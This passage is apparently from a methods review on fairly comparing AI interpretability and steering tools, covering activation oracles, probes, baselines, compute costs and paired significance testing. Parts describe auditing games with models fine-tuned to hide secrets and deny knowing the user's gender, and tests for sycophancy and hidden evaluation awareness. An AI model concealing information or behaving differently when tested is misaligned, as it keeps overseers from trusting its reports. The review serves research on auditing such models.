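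The best way to select features is still an open question. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token gives better steering than selecting them by Arad and colleagues' score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores does not work best. Together with the two replies, these results suggest that AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but none of them shows SAEs outperforming prompting.

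### Steering vectors trained on preferences

Most trained methods on AxBench learn to reproduce example responses, as SFT does. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that objective with one based on preferences. Its method, RePS, trains a single intervention to add a concept when applied in one direction and suppress it when applied in the other. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need a frozen reference model.

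In reported experiments on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat every existing steering method trained with a language-modeling objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. For suppressing concepts, it matched the language-modeling objective on Gemma-2 and beat it on the larger Gemma-3 models. It also withstood jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's instructions) that defeated prompting.

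The training objective can therefore change a steering method's results even when the method still edits activations. The CrowS-Pairs results on Llama are consistent with this: DPO's log-likelihood difference is 0.79 lower than SFT's, while LIT's is only 0.12 lower than DPO's. If SFT had been the only fine-tuning baseline, LIT would have appeared to gain 0.91 from steering through activations. A steering comparison should include a preference-trained baseline, and ideally two, one that edits activations and one that edits weights.

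### Side effects

A method can improve its score by damaging the model. Suppose training made Llama less certain about everything, so that every difference in log-likelihood shrank by 9%. Its average difference on CrowS-Pairs would fall from 4.05 to about 3.70, the same as LIT's, although it would prefer the stereotyped sentence as often as before. LIT also lowered the percentage of stereotyped preferences, so a loss of certainty can't fully explain its result. That loss could account for part of the log-likelihood improvement, and measuring how well the steered model predicts ordinary text would show whether it does.

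Fluency needs more than one measure. Perplexity, the usual one, is

exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

where a separate language model supplies the probabilities for a text of n tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text, but "hair hair hair" is very predictable. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, therefore also had a language model judge whether the text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. They checked those judgements against human ratings. The sentiment test in the LatentQA paper has a useful addition, the share of distinct word sequences. For sequences of three words, LIT scored 0.73 and 0.68 in the two directions, against 0.58 and 0.64 for RepE, so repetition doesn't explain its results.

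Side effects also depend on how strongly a method steers the model. On AxBench, the score for following instructions fell steadily as steering strength rose, for every method. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a strength of 2 in one method isn't equivalent to a strength of 2 in another, so they compare methods by how far each one moves the activations. They tested several methods on ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, and found that interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse than prompting. For LIT, SFT and DPO, the number of training steps plays a similar role to steering strength, so a researcher should save each model at several points in training and compare side effects at equal levels of success.

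The damage may not show in text about the steered topic. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might become worse at arithmetic, or refuse harmless questions about nationality. Researchers should therefore run the same tests of unrelated abilities on every arm of the comparison, including the placebo, before and after training. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces a suite for evaluating steering methods along several dimensions.

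Testing generalisation matters most when the methods being compared were trained on different data. SFT and DPO were trained on sentences much like those in CrowS-Pairs, while LIT was trained on ordinary instructions and still changed the scores on those sentences. A second test could have the models write job references or advice for people from different groups, with judges who don't know which method produced each text. DPO would no longer benefit from having been trained on similar sentences, and the test would show whether a method had changed what the model writes as well as which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability.

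## Comparisons on auditing tasks

Someone who has to check a model before its release may not care why a tool works. If a trained decoder reveals a dangerous behaviour that every other tool missed, training it was worthwhile, and a baseline with matched training matters little to the decision to use it. On this view, researchers should compare finished tools by what they reveal, regardless of what was used to build them.

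This is a good argument for accepting unequal ingredients, but it sets a demanding standard of its own. A new tool improves an audit only where the existing ones fail:

added value = P(new tool succeeds and every existing tool fails)

Average scores don't determine how much a decoder adds to prompting. If each uncovers 10 of the same 20 secrets, together they could uncover anywhere from 10 to 20, so the decoder could add anywhere from none to half of the secrets.

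### Models with planted secrets

In an auditing game, researchers fine-tune a model to keep a secret or behave oddly, and auditors try to work out what they did. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score every guess. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- The Taboo models, based on Gemma-2-9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it.
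- The User Gender models, also based on Gemma-2-9B, answer as if the user were a woman (or a man) and deny knowing the user's gender.
- The Secret Side Constraint model, based on Llama-3.3-70B, obeys an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as plain characters, and won't reveal what it says.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave unnaturally clear traces in a model's activations, which would make any tool that reads activations look more effective than it is. For the first two kinds, Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten unrelated chat examples for every example that taught the secret.

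They then compared white-box tools, which use the model's internals, with black-box tools, which use only text. The white-box tools included the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features. The most effective black-box tool was prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. A small language model then reads each tool's output and guesses the secret.

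### Oracles against the earlier tools

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles on all three secrets. They prompted each model to reveal its secret, recorded its activations on that prompt, and asked the oracle one question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models.

The fourth task was model diffing, or finding out how fine-tuning has changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the oracle. They compared the oracle with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), a method by Minder and colleagues that applies patching and steering to the same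 differences.

| Task | Best white-box rival | Activation Oracle | Oracle compared with the best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 4% (logit lens) | 21% | As good or better |
| User Gender | Lower than the oracle (sparse autoencoder) | 97% | As good or better |
| Secret Side Constraint | 52% (logit lens) | 59% | Worse |
| Model diffing | About 2 out of 5 (ADL) | About 2 out of 5 | Slightly better |

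The oracle beats white-box tools most clearly on Taboo, although it still misses about four words in five. The averages don't show whether it finds words that prefilling misses. An auditor could also play the game and try to guess the word from the model's hints. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the hints in the training data were sufficient to identify the word, and they acknowledge that the hints sometimes give it away.

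Some of the oracle's 7-point lead on the side constraint could come from its ability to decode Base64 rather than from better reading of activations. The oracle is a copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which has some ability to decode Base64 without fine-tuning, and it received activations for the whole prompt, so it might have recovered the encoded string and decoded it. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose a guessing model for the rival method that couldn't decode Base64, because anyone with the prompt can do that with a standard program.

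The tie on model diffing is hard to interpret because both tools scored near what may be the ceiling. A GPT-5 agent received one tool's output, could question both models, and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. A second model graded the hypothesis from 1 to 5, giving 2 for naming the right topic and higher scores for noticing that something was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 is close to the maximum, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic (in 18% of its answers). But the models gave bad advice within their topics. An agent that asked for financial advice and recognised the answer as unsafe could apparently have scored 4, so a better tool may have been able to score higher.

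### Tuning effort on each side

Karvonen and colleagues took the other tools' scores from Cywiński and colleagues, who had optimised a pipeline of one to four steps by hand for each task. They compared the oracle with the best of several tools. For the oracle, they chose between only two questions per task. On model diffing, they used a single question and never revised it, while ADL needed about 100 trial outputs to set its steering strength. The oracle therefore had less tuning for each task than the tools it was compared with, which makes its results more impressive.

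Other differences helped the oracle. On Taboo, a model with 4 billion parameters guessed the answer from the logit lens's output, while the oracle had 9 billion and answered directly. The logit lens's 4% score therefore also depends on how well a small model interprets a list of words, and a stronger model might have raised it. On the side constraint, the guessing model had 8 billion parameters and the oracle had 70 billion. The guessing model got five attempts at this task, which favoured the baseline, but GPT-4.1 shortened the oracle's answers into the phrases that the scoring expected.

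The copied scores may also come from different secret words. Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 Taboo models, whereas Cywiński and colleagues name only three words ("gold", "moon" and "flag"). If the 4% covers only those three, part of the difference could be due to some words being easier to find than others.

On Taboo, the choice of which activations to read mattered as much as the choice of tool. When the narrow decoder (trained only on LatentQA data) read one well-chosen activation instead of the whole sequence, its score rose from about the logit lens's to about the fully trained oracle's. The best position was the token that opens the assistant's turn, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't test which position works best. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and used the whole sequence in their main comparison, even though a single token worked better on Taboo.

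Small training choices also affect the results. On User Gender, where guessing gives 50%, the narrow decoder scored 91% at its best learning rate but 65% at the next best, losing almost two thirds of its lead over chance. A team that trained this decoder only once, at a learning rate suited to another model, could report in good faith that it barely worked.

### Sharing the cost of training

An oracle for Gemma-2-9B took about 12 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one for Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200. Counting all of this compute toward a single audit would be unfair, because the same oracle can answer any number of questions about its original model and that model's fine-tuned versions. But leaving out the training compute would give the oracle an unfair advantage, and so would counting only the final run, since trying six learning rates on Gemma at 12 hours each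 takes about 72 GPU-hours. Each new base model also needs its own oracle.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, notes in a summary of the project that using an oracle also takes a lot of computation. Answering one question about an activation takes more computation than producing the activation did, while running a linear probe takes almost none. However, each new property needs a new probe with its own labels.

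Let F be the cost of training the oracle, c the cost of one answer, and L the cost of labelling data and fitting one probe. To ask Q different questions about N activations each, the costs are

oracle: F + Q × N × c

probes: Q × L

The oracle is cheaper when

N × c < L − F/Q

Suppose the oracle takes 12 GPU-hours to train and one GPU-second per answer, and the probe for each question takes the equivalent of 3 GPU-hours. With 20 questions, the oracle's total is lower for up to 8,640 activations per question, but with four questions or fewer it is never lower. An audit usually involves many questions about a few activations, which favours an oracle, while probes are better suited to a monitor that checks every message for the same few problems.

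The formula applies only where a probe is possible. A researcher can't train a probe to recognise a secret word without knowing which words to include, and Anthropic gives oracles' ability to work without such a list as one of the main reasons to develop them. For Taboo, the relevant comparison is with the resources needed for prefilling and the logit lens, neither of which requires labels. ADL needs its 100 trial outputs again for each new task, because a researcher has to repeat the tuning.

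### Safety tasks where oracles struggled

The secret-keeping tests involve a fact that the model learned in fine-tuning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* instead examines what a model is doing at a particular moment. The researchers tested the released Qwen3 oracles without further training, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target.

| Task | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
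| Detect that a user's preference swayed the model's reasoning | AUC 0.60 | 0.77 for a linear probe, tested on its own training data |
| Predict which of two answers the model is about to give | AUC 0.55 | 0.50 by chance |
| Name the information missing from a puzzle | 0 of 54 | – |
| Predict the answer to an arithmetic problem | The same few numbers each time | – |
| Explain why the model is about to backtrack | About 10% correct and specific | About 5% after removing cases that a text-only model could answer |
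| Choose the reason for backtracking from four options | 66% | 47% for a model given only the text at that point |
| Predict the next tokens of the reasoning | F1 of 38% | 30% for a model given the same text |
| Predict the previous tokens | F1 of 45% | 20% for a model given the same text |

(F1 combines the share of predicted tokens that are right with the share of the right tokens that the oracle predicted.)

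The first four results are close to chance or worse, on tasks the researchers designed so that recovering nearby text wouldn't help. In the sycophancy test, for instance, the reasoning defended the user's preferred answer without mentioning the user. The oracle did better on backtracking. The researchers then planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and left the tokens at the point of measurement unchanged, but the oracle correctly changed its explanation only when it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

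Some of these tests are too small to settle much. The sycophancy test used 10 prompts with a hint about the user's preference and 10 without. If each prompt contributes one score, the standard error of an AUC when there is no real signal is

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

A score of 0.60 is less than one standard error above chance, but a moderately good detector could also score 0.60 by bad luck. Comparing it with the probe's 0.77 isn't fair to the oracle, because the probe may have memorised its training data. The oracle's success on the multiple-choice test is just as uncertain, because the test had only 15 questions, and 66% against 47% means about 10 correct answers against 7.

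*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the poor result on sycophancy largely to the use of accuracy instead of AUC. But the 0.60 was already an AUC, so the gap between it and the 0.83 on the newer test more likely comes from the target models and test items. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a further precaution when asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers ask the question with "evaluation" and "deployment" in both orders, compare the raw scores for the two words, and average the results.

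Vague answers are harder to correct for by rescoring. In a separate check of 77 answers about reasoning on varied problems, a language model judged almost half to be vague or generic. An auditor can't act on an answer that would fit almost any problem, and a lenient judge may count it as correct. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data and activations from several layers made answers more specific, raising the score from 0.076 to 0.205, where zero is chance.

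Confident mistakes are also a problem, because an auditor doesn't have the answer key. One remedy in the same paper is to ask the oracle ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight agree. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the items but was right on 94.3% of those. An auditor would therefore get correct words for about 18% of the items and wrong words for about 1%. However, the filter can't catch a fixed guess, because an oracle that answered "10" to every arithmetic problem would give the same answer all ten times.

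The best evidence that an oracle can find what other methods miss comes from a steering test. The researchers added a vector for talking like a pirate to the target's activations at increasing strengths. At a low strength, the text was almost unchanged, and the oracle detected the shift while a language model reading the text did not. At full strength, the target produced only a string of fours and the oracle returned nothing. The test covered one concept in one model, and a researcher would need the oracle's false-alarm rate on unsteered text to know how useful its detections are.

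These failures are consistent with the successes on planted secrets. A secret word affects everything a Taboo model says, so its trace may be strong and present at many positions, while the reason for one step of reasoning may appear only briefly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned models differ from the originals in only a few ways, and that ordinary post-training causes richer changes. An auditor looking for an unplanned problem in a released model can't assume the success rates on planted secrets will carry over.

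### Prompting, probes and fine-tuned monitors

For many everyday problems, the baseline that matters is asking the model directly. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to describe the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details it gave. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, including two of the errors. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own claims worked about as well. Karvonen and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal, and the lack of a clear advantage was one reason they didn't pursue hallucination detection as a main test.

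A larger study found a task of this kind where prompting was not enough. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, negative film reviews and false answers to obscure factual questions. They compared four kinds of monitor:

- asking the model directly and comparing its raw scores for "Yes" and "No"
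- an ordinary linear probe on the activations
- a "prompted probe", which reads the activations after the model has also received the question
- a probe on sparse autoencoder features

The prompted probe was generally the best of the three kinds of probe when there were few labels. With plenty of labels, all three could beat asking the model directly, and they did substantially better on false answers. Someone who proposes an oracle for detecting hallucinations should therefore compare it with a prompted probe as well as a prompt. Tillman and Mossing caution that they put little effort into their prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so their results probably underestimate prompting.

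Their work also shows how much the cost of a baseline depends on its design. Suppose a monitor checks each conversation for N kinds of problem. Let G be the cost of processing the conversation and s the cost of processing a short question after it. If the question comes first, the model has to process the conversation again for every problem. If it comes last, the model can reuse one pass:

question first: about N × G

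question last: G + N × s

If s is 5% of G, checking for 20 problems takes 20G of compute the first way and 2G the second. Putting the question last kept most of the prompted probe's benefit, so an evaluation that used the higher figure for the probe would exaggerate how much compute other methods save. The autoencoder's compute is less visible at run time, but Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

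They didn't fine-tune a monitor for these tasks, although they describe fine-tuning as often the method of choice when labels are available. They mention only that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. Because that model had more labels, the result doesn't show which approach works better with the same resources. A fair test would give the probe and the fine-tuned monitor the same labels and count the computation each uses in training and on each message. A probe on activations that the model has already computed would need much less computation per message, but a fine-tuned monitor might be accurate enough to justify the extra computation on high-risk messages.

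*Building Better Activation Oracles* provides the closest evidence on fine-tuned decoders. It reports that extra training on particular tasks didn't make an oracle outperform linear probes. The oracle takes far more compute to run, so equalising the compute budgets would only strengthen the case for probes on those tasks.

### Rivals that don't run properly

All of these comparisons assume that the baseline tool works as its inventors intended. If a bug makes the baseline perform worse, the results look the same as if the new method were better, and the researchers who benefit have little reason to look for the bug.

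In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) use a trained network to turn a scientific paper into a LoRA adapter, so that a language model with the adapter can answer questions about the paper. They planned to compare this method with a LatentQA decoder but couldn't reproduce LatentQA from the released code and checkpoint. They reported no scores for it, because a broken decoder's failures would have made their own method look good.

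Mansuri and colleagues substituted untrained patching on Qwen3-4B and tuned the layer, the number of placeholders and the prompt. One prompt led the model to reply that the document was empty, while another produced some information about its topic. Text generated by the adapters identified its source among 100 abstracts 91.8% of the time, compared with 6.0% for patching and 1% for chance. This compares a trained method with an untrained one, so it doesn't show how the adapters would compare with a working LatentQA decoder. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that patching needs no training and that their results don't rule out other ways of decoding activations.

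Failure to reproduce a tool's results still matters to someone who wants to use the released version. It is much weaker evidence about the method, since Li and colleagues trained LIT decoders that came fairly close to the published results. Copying a competing method's published scores, as Karvonen and colleagues did, avoids the risk of running it incorrectly, and the people who tuned that method had every reason to make it work. However, the published scores may come from different test items and guessing models.

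A retrained baseline can also work and still differ from the original method. Karvonen and colleagues' narrow decoder uses the LatentQA data, but it adds activations to the placeholders instead of overwriting them, and half of its examples contain only one to three activations. Its scores on the secret-keeping tasks therefore don't show how well Pan and colleagues' original decoder would have done.

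Before using a competing method in a new comparison, researchers can run it on the test from its original paper. For LIT, that test could be the six factual relations, on which it averaged 70% in the original experiment and 64% in Li and colleagues' rerun. If a new copy of LIT scored 10%, the researchers would know to fix it before testing it on anything else.

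## A worked design for a fair comparison

Suppose a team has trained a new decoder for an open model with 8 billion parameters and wants to compare it with older tools. Before choosing baselines, the team should write down the claim it hopes to support, because which baselines are fair depends on the claim.

The team settles on the falsifiable claim that the decoder answers questions about what the target has learned more accurately than a model with the same training that reads the target's input text. It also sets 2 percentage points in advance as the smallest lead worth detecting.

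### The target, the questions and the arms

Some of the right answers have to depend on the target's weights, so the team fine-tunes a copy of the model on changed facts about some countries, athletes and companies, and uses this copy as the target. The decoder starts from the original model and trains on that model's activations, so it has not been trained on the changed facts.

The test has 400 questions, 100 about facts the team changed and 300 about facts it didn't change. The main claim covers both kinds, because a user wouldn't know which of the target's beliefs are unusual. Half of the questions are yes-or-no and half are open. The answer key consists of the target's own answers, and the team drops any question if rewording it changes the target's answer.

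The study has seven arms (methods run under fixed conditions). The table compares the decoder with each of the other six.

| Compare the decoder with | What differs | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned patching | All of the decoder's training | The total effect of training, including format and guessing |
| A linear probe with the same activations and labels | A language model in place of a linear map | What the language model adds to the labelled data |
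| The same decoder with shuffled activations | Which question the activations belong to | How much the answers depend on the activations |
| The same starting model, trained on text | Text in place of activations | Whether activations are more useful than the text, given equal training |
| The same decoder on a target that lacks the knowledge | What the target has learned | How much of the score comes from the target's knowledge |
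| The best black-box method | Almost everything | Practical value to an auditor |

Some of these arms need extra rules. The team shuffles activations only between questions of the same type, so a question about a currency always comes with activations for some country. The team uses the probe only where the answers form a fixed list and labels are available to train it. The original model serves as the target that lacks the knowledge, and this comparison uses only the 100 changed facts.

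Asking the target is the best black-box method here, and it would score close to 100% because the answer key comes from the target's own replies. The study can still test a claim about reading activations, but it can't show that the decoder would help an auditor. To show that, the team needs information that the target can't or won't report.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built three tests of this kind, in which a model had to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost all of 32 wordings of the request. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The black-box arm should therefore use the strongest model available, while the text-trained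 arm has to start from the same model as the decoder.

### Equal terms for every arm

Each arm gets the same minimum number of attempts to find good settings, for example eight, on validation questions that are separate from the 400 test questions. An attempt can take far more compute for one method than for another. Zhao and colleagues needed about 15 GPU-hours to train one LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 0.05 GPU-hours to collect one set of predictions from a baseline. One training run therefore uses as much compute as about 300 attempts at patching, so the team can keep tuning patching until its validation score stops rising.

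Every arm also gets its own layer, chosen on the validation questions. When Zhao and colleagues tried six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes did best at layer 21, LatentQA at layer 27 and their own inverter at layer 31. Using one layer for all three would have put at least two of them at a disadvantage. But they always inserted the vector at the same layer for Patchscopes, and a fully tuned version would vary that too. The choice of layer can matter as much as a new training method. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the overall score by 0.025, almost as much as replacing web text with the target's own output did.

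The team should use the same method to choose when to stop training. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluations improved early in training, but some later declined even as the training reward kept rising.

Every arm is scored the same way, with one answer per question, the same length limit, and a judge that doesn't know which method produced the answer. The judge should count wrong answers separately from missing ones. Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. The LatentQA decoder gave the right name for 9% of patients and a false one for 90%, while their inverter, after preference training, gave the right name for 3% and a false one for 10%. Accuracy alone would favour the decoder, even though it gave ten false names for every correct one.

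The results also need a lower and an upper bound for comparison. The same inverter gave the right sex for 70% of patients, and so did a model that received no information about the patient. A model that read the original sentence scored 100%. Belinkov calls such an upper bound a skyline.

Finally, the test should include some types of question that neither the decoder nor the text-trained model was trained on. If both were trained on questions about currencies and sports, for instance, the test could include questions about constellations. The team reports these scores separately, because success on the other types may come from training on similar questions.

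### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the four main arms produce the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Arm | Correct answers out of 400 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 280 | 70 |
| Tuned patching | 128 | 32 |
| Decoder with shuffled activations | 180 | 45 |
| Same model trained on text | 272 | 68 |

In the main comparison, the decoder scores 38 points higher than patching. Training made the decoder much better at this test, but this result alone doesn't show how.

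The decoder still scores 45% when the team shuffles its activations, giving it activations from the wrong question. That is 13 points more than patching scores with activations from the right question. Half of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model that answers in the right format can do well by guessing. Shuffling lowers the decoder's score by 25 points, which is good evidence that its answers depend on the activations, but this drop may overstate how much they contribute. A decoder that reads activations well can score lower with shuffled ones than it would by guessing.

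*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses mismatched activations to set a floor for a different measure, the similarity between an activation and its reconstruction. It rescales the similarity so that the floor becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. The same formula applied to accuracy gives

(70 − 45) / (100 − 45) = 0.45

This makes it easier to compare decoders on tests where guessing succeeds at different rates.

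The decoder scores only 2 points higher than the text-trained model. Evidently, a model with the same training can get most of the same answers right by reading the text.

The three differences (38, 25 and 2) add up to 65, far more than the headline gap. The lead over patching and the loss from shuffling overlap, because any improvement in reading that came from training raises both. The comparison with the text-trained model isn't part of the headline gap, which is between two other methods.

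Running patching with shuffled activations as well would show how much of the headline gap depends on having the right activations, and it requires no training. If patching scored 28% with shuffled activations, the right activations would add 4 points to patching's score and 25 to the decoder's. Training would then have increased the gain from the right activations by 21 points, and the other 17 points of the gap would remain even with the wrong activations.

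### Testing the 2-point lead

The decoder and the text-trained model answered the same questions, so the team can compare them question by question.

| | Text-trained model right | Text-trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder right | 252 | 28 |
| Decoder wrong | 20 | 100 |

The 352 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong don't favour either one. McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be equally likely to go either way. With b for the questions only the decoder got right and c for those only the text-trained model got right, the statistic is

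(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (8 − 1)² / 48 ≈ 1.02

Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which accounts for b and c being whole numbers. The result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, so two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much in roughly three out of ten such tests. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this version of the test when there are at least 25 disagreements, and an exact binomial calculation when there are fewer.

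The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points when the team pairs the two models' answers and 3.3 when it treats the scores as independent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts on the same documents, calls an unpaired test on such data both invalid and less powerful. The paired standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the team can't claim that the decoder is better than the text-trained model, or that the two are equally good.

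Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions that a paired test needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real). The variance σ² is the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus δ². The models disagree on 12% of questions, so for a 2-point difference

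σ² = 0.12 − 0.02² = 0.1196

N ≈ 7.85 × 0.1196 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,350

With 400 questions, the test has 80% power only for differences of about 4.8 points or more. Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of multiplying the sample size from an unpaired-test calculator by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' answers. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala checked, this shortcut would give about 1,170 questions here, half the number needed.

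The team can do this calculation before the test, because it can estimate how often the models disagree from the validation questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) compared systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and found a correlation of 0.99 between agreement rates on the validation and test questions. The paper advises against calculating power from the difference observed in a finished experiment. The 2 points in the formula are the target the team chose at the start, and they match the observed lead only by coincidence.

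Card and colleagues explain that a test that is too small also exaggerates the differences it finds. With 48 disagreements, the decoder would have to lead by at least 16 questions, or 4 points, for a significant result. If its true lead were 2 points, the result would be significant only about one time in six, and the published lead would then be at least double the true one.

Choosing better questions can help as much as adding more. Suppose the 100 questions about changed facts included 22 of the 28 that only the decoder got right, but 4 of the 20 that only the text-trained model got right. The decoder would then lead by 18 points on those questions, with a p-value of about 0.001. That would be strong evidence that the decoder reads something the text doesn't provide. The comparison with the original model could then test whether that information comes from the target's knowledge. The result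 would count fully only if the team had planned, before seeing any scores, to analyse these questions separately.

### Several tests and several training runs

If six independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%. The main claim can keep the 5% threshold because the team chose that claim in advance and tests it with a single comparison. For the other comparisons, the team can use the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, as *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* does. With five secondary comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If the team added the comparison on the changed facts as a sixth, its p-value of 0.001 would still pass, because the strictest threshold would be 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

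These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a model that fails to recognise a country may get every question about it wrong. Kotawala allowed for such links between questions on the same subject in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. The test was then too small to separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, up from four.

Counting one question several times causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues averaged LIT's scores over 15 source layers, so each question had 15 answers. Treating those as answers to 15 separate questions would make a comparison seem far more precise than it is. The team should first average the answers to each question, then treat all the questions about one country as a group when calculating the margins of error.

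McNemar's test also ignores variation between training runs, which might reverse a 2-point lead. Bazzani and Mossing trained three versions of each method and compared the versions that shared a seed. They left their test of whether a model had fabricated information out of the comparison between methods because its results varied so much between seeds.

More questions can't remove this variation. If the decoder's lead varied between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an average lead of 2 points with 80% power would take about

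7.85 × 3² / 2² ≈ 18 pairs of runs

Few teams could find the resources to do that. A team that runs three seeds should report the result of each and base its claims about the method only on differences much larger than the variation between runs.

### A reduced design

A team with a finished decoder and very little computing power can keep four arms that need no further training: the decoder, the decoder with shuffled activations, tuned patching, and untrained models that read the text. The last arm should include both the decoder's starting model and a stronger one. At 0.05 GPU-hours per set of predictions, 100 sets would take about 5 GPU-hours, not counting any charges for the stronger model.

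This design supports the claims that a particular decoder's answers depend on the activations and that the decoder is more accurate than tuned patching on the questions tested. It also shows whether a user could do as well by giving the text to an ordinary model. But it can't show whether activations are more useful than text when the models reading them have had the same training, or whether another run of the same method would work as well.

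If the team has the compute for one more training run, it should train the text-reading model, because the main claim depends on that comparison. The team could also test the target's knowledge without fine-tuning a model itself, by using someone else's fine-tuned model with planted facts, provided the decoder was made for the original version of that model.

### The arms for a steering claim

If the team claims that the decoder can steer the target, most of the arms have to change.

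| Arm for reading | Replacement for steering |
|---|---|
| Tuned patching | The same steering procedure with an untrained copy as the decoder |
| Linear probe | A single steering direction fitted to the same examples |
| Shuffled activations | Steering towards an unrelated behaviour |
| Text-trained model | SFT and DPO with the same instructions and description of the wanted behaviour |
| Target that lacks the knowledge | None |
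| Best black-box method | The best prompt |

The team also replaces the answer key with measures of the target's behaviour, and compares side effects at equal levels of success.

### Would these demands stop useful work?

The controls require less compute than a critic might expect from a design with seven arms, several seeds and thousands of questions. Zhao and colleagues needed about 24 GPU-hours to train one Activation Oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, eight tuning runs and two more seeds would take 240 GPU-hours for the decoder, and about the same for the text-trained model. Their whole project took about 2,900 GPU-hours, so adding a control of that size would have increased the total by about 8%.

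Leaving out controls has a downside too, because other people may spend time on a tool that doesn't help them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent could read the transcript and, in some conditions, use an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted secrets. Here, none of them made the agent's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone, even after the researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

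The objection is stronger for early work. The first version of a good idea may lose to a well-tuned older method, and requiring every new decoder to win all six comparisons would discourage people from publishing early versions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that Activation Oracles improved considerably after their first version.

The team in the example can still publish its decoder and report the 38-point lead over tuned patching and the 25-point loss from shuffling. But it can't claim that the decoder is more accurate than a model trained to read the text, because the results on the 400 questions as a whole don't show that.
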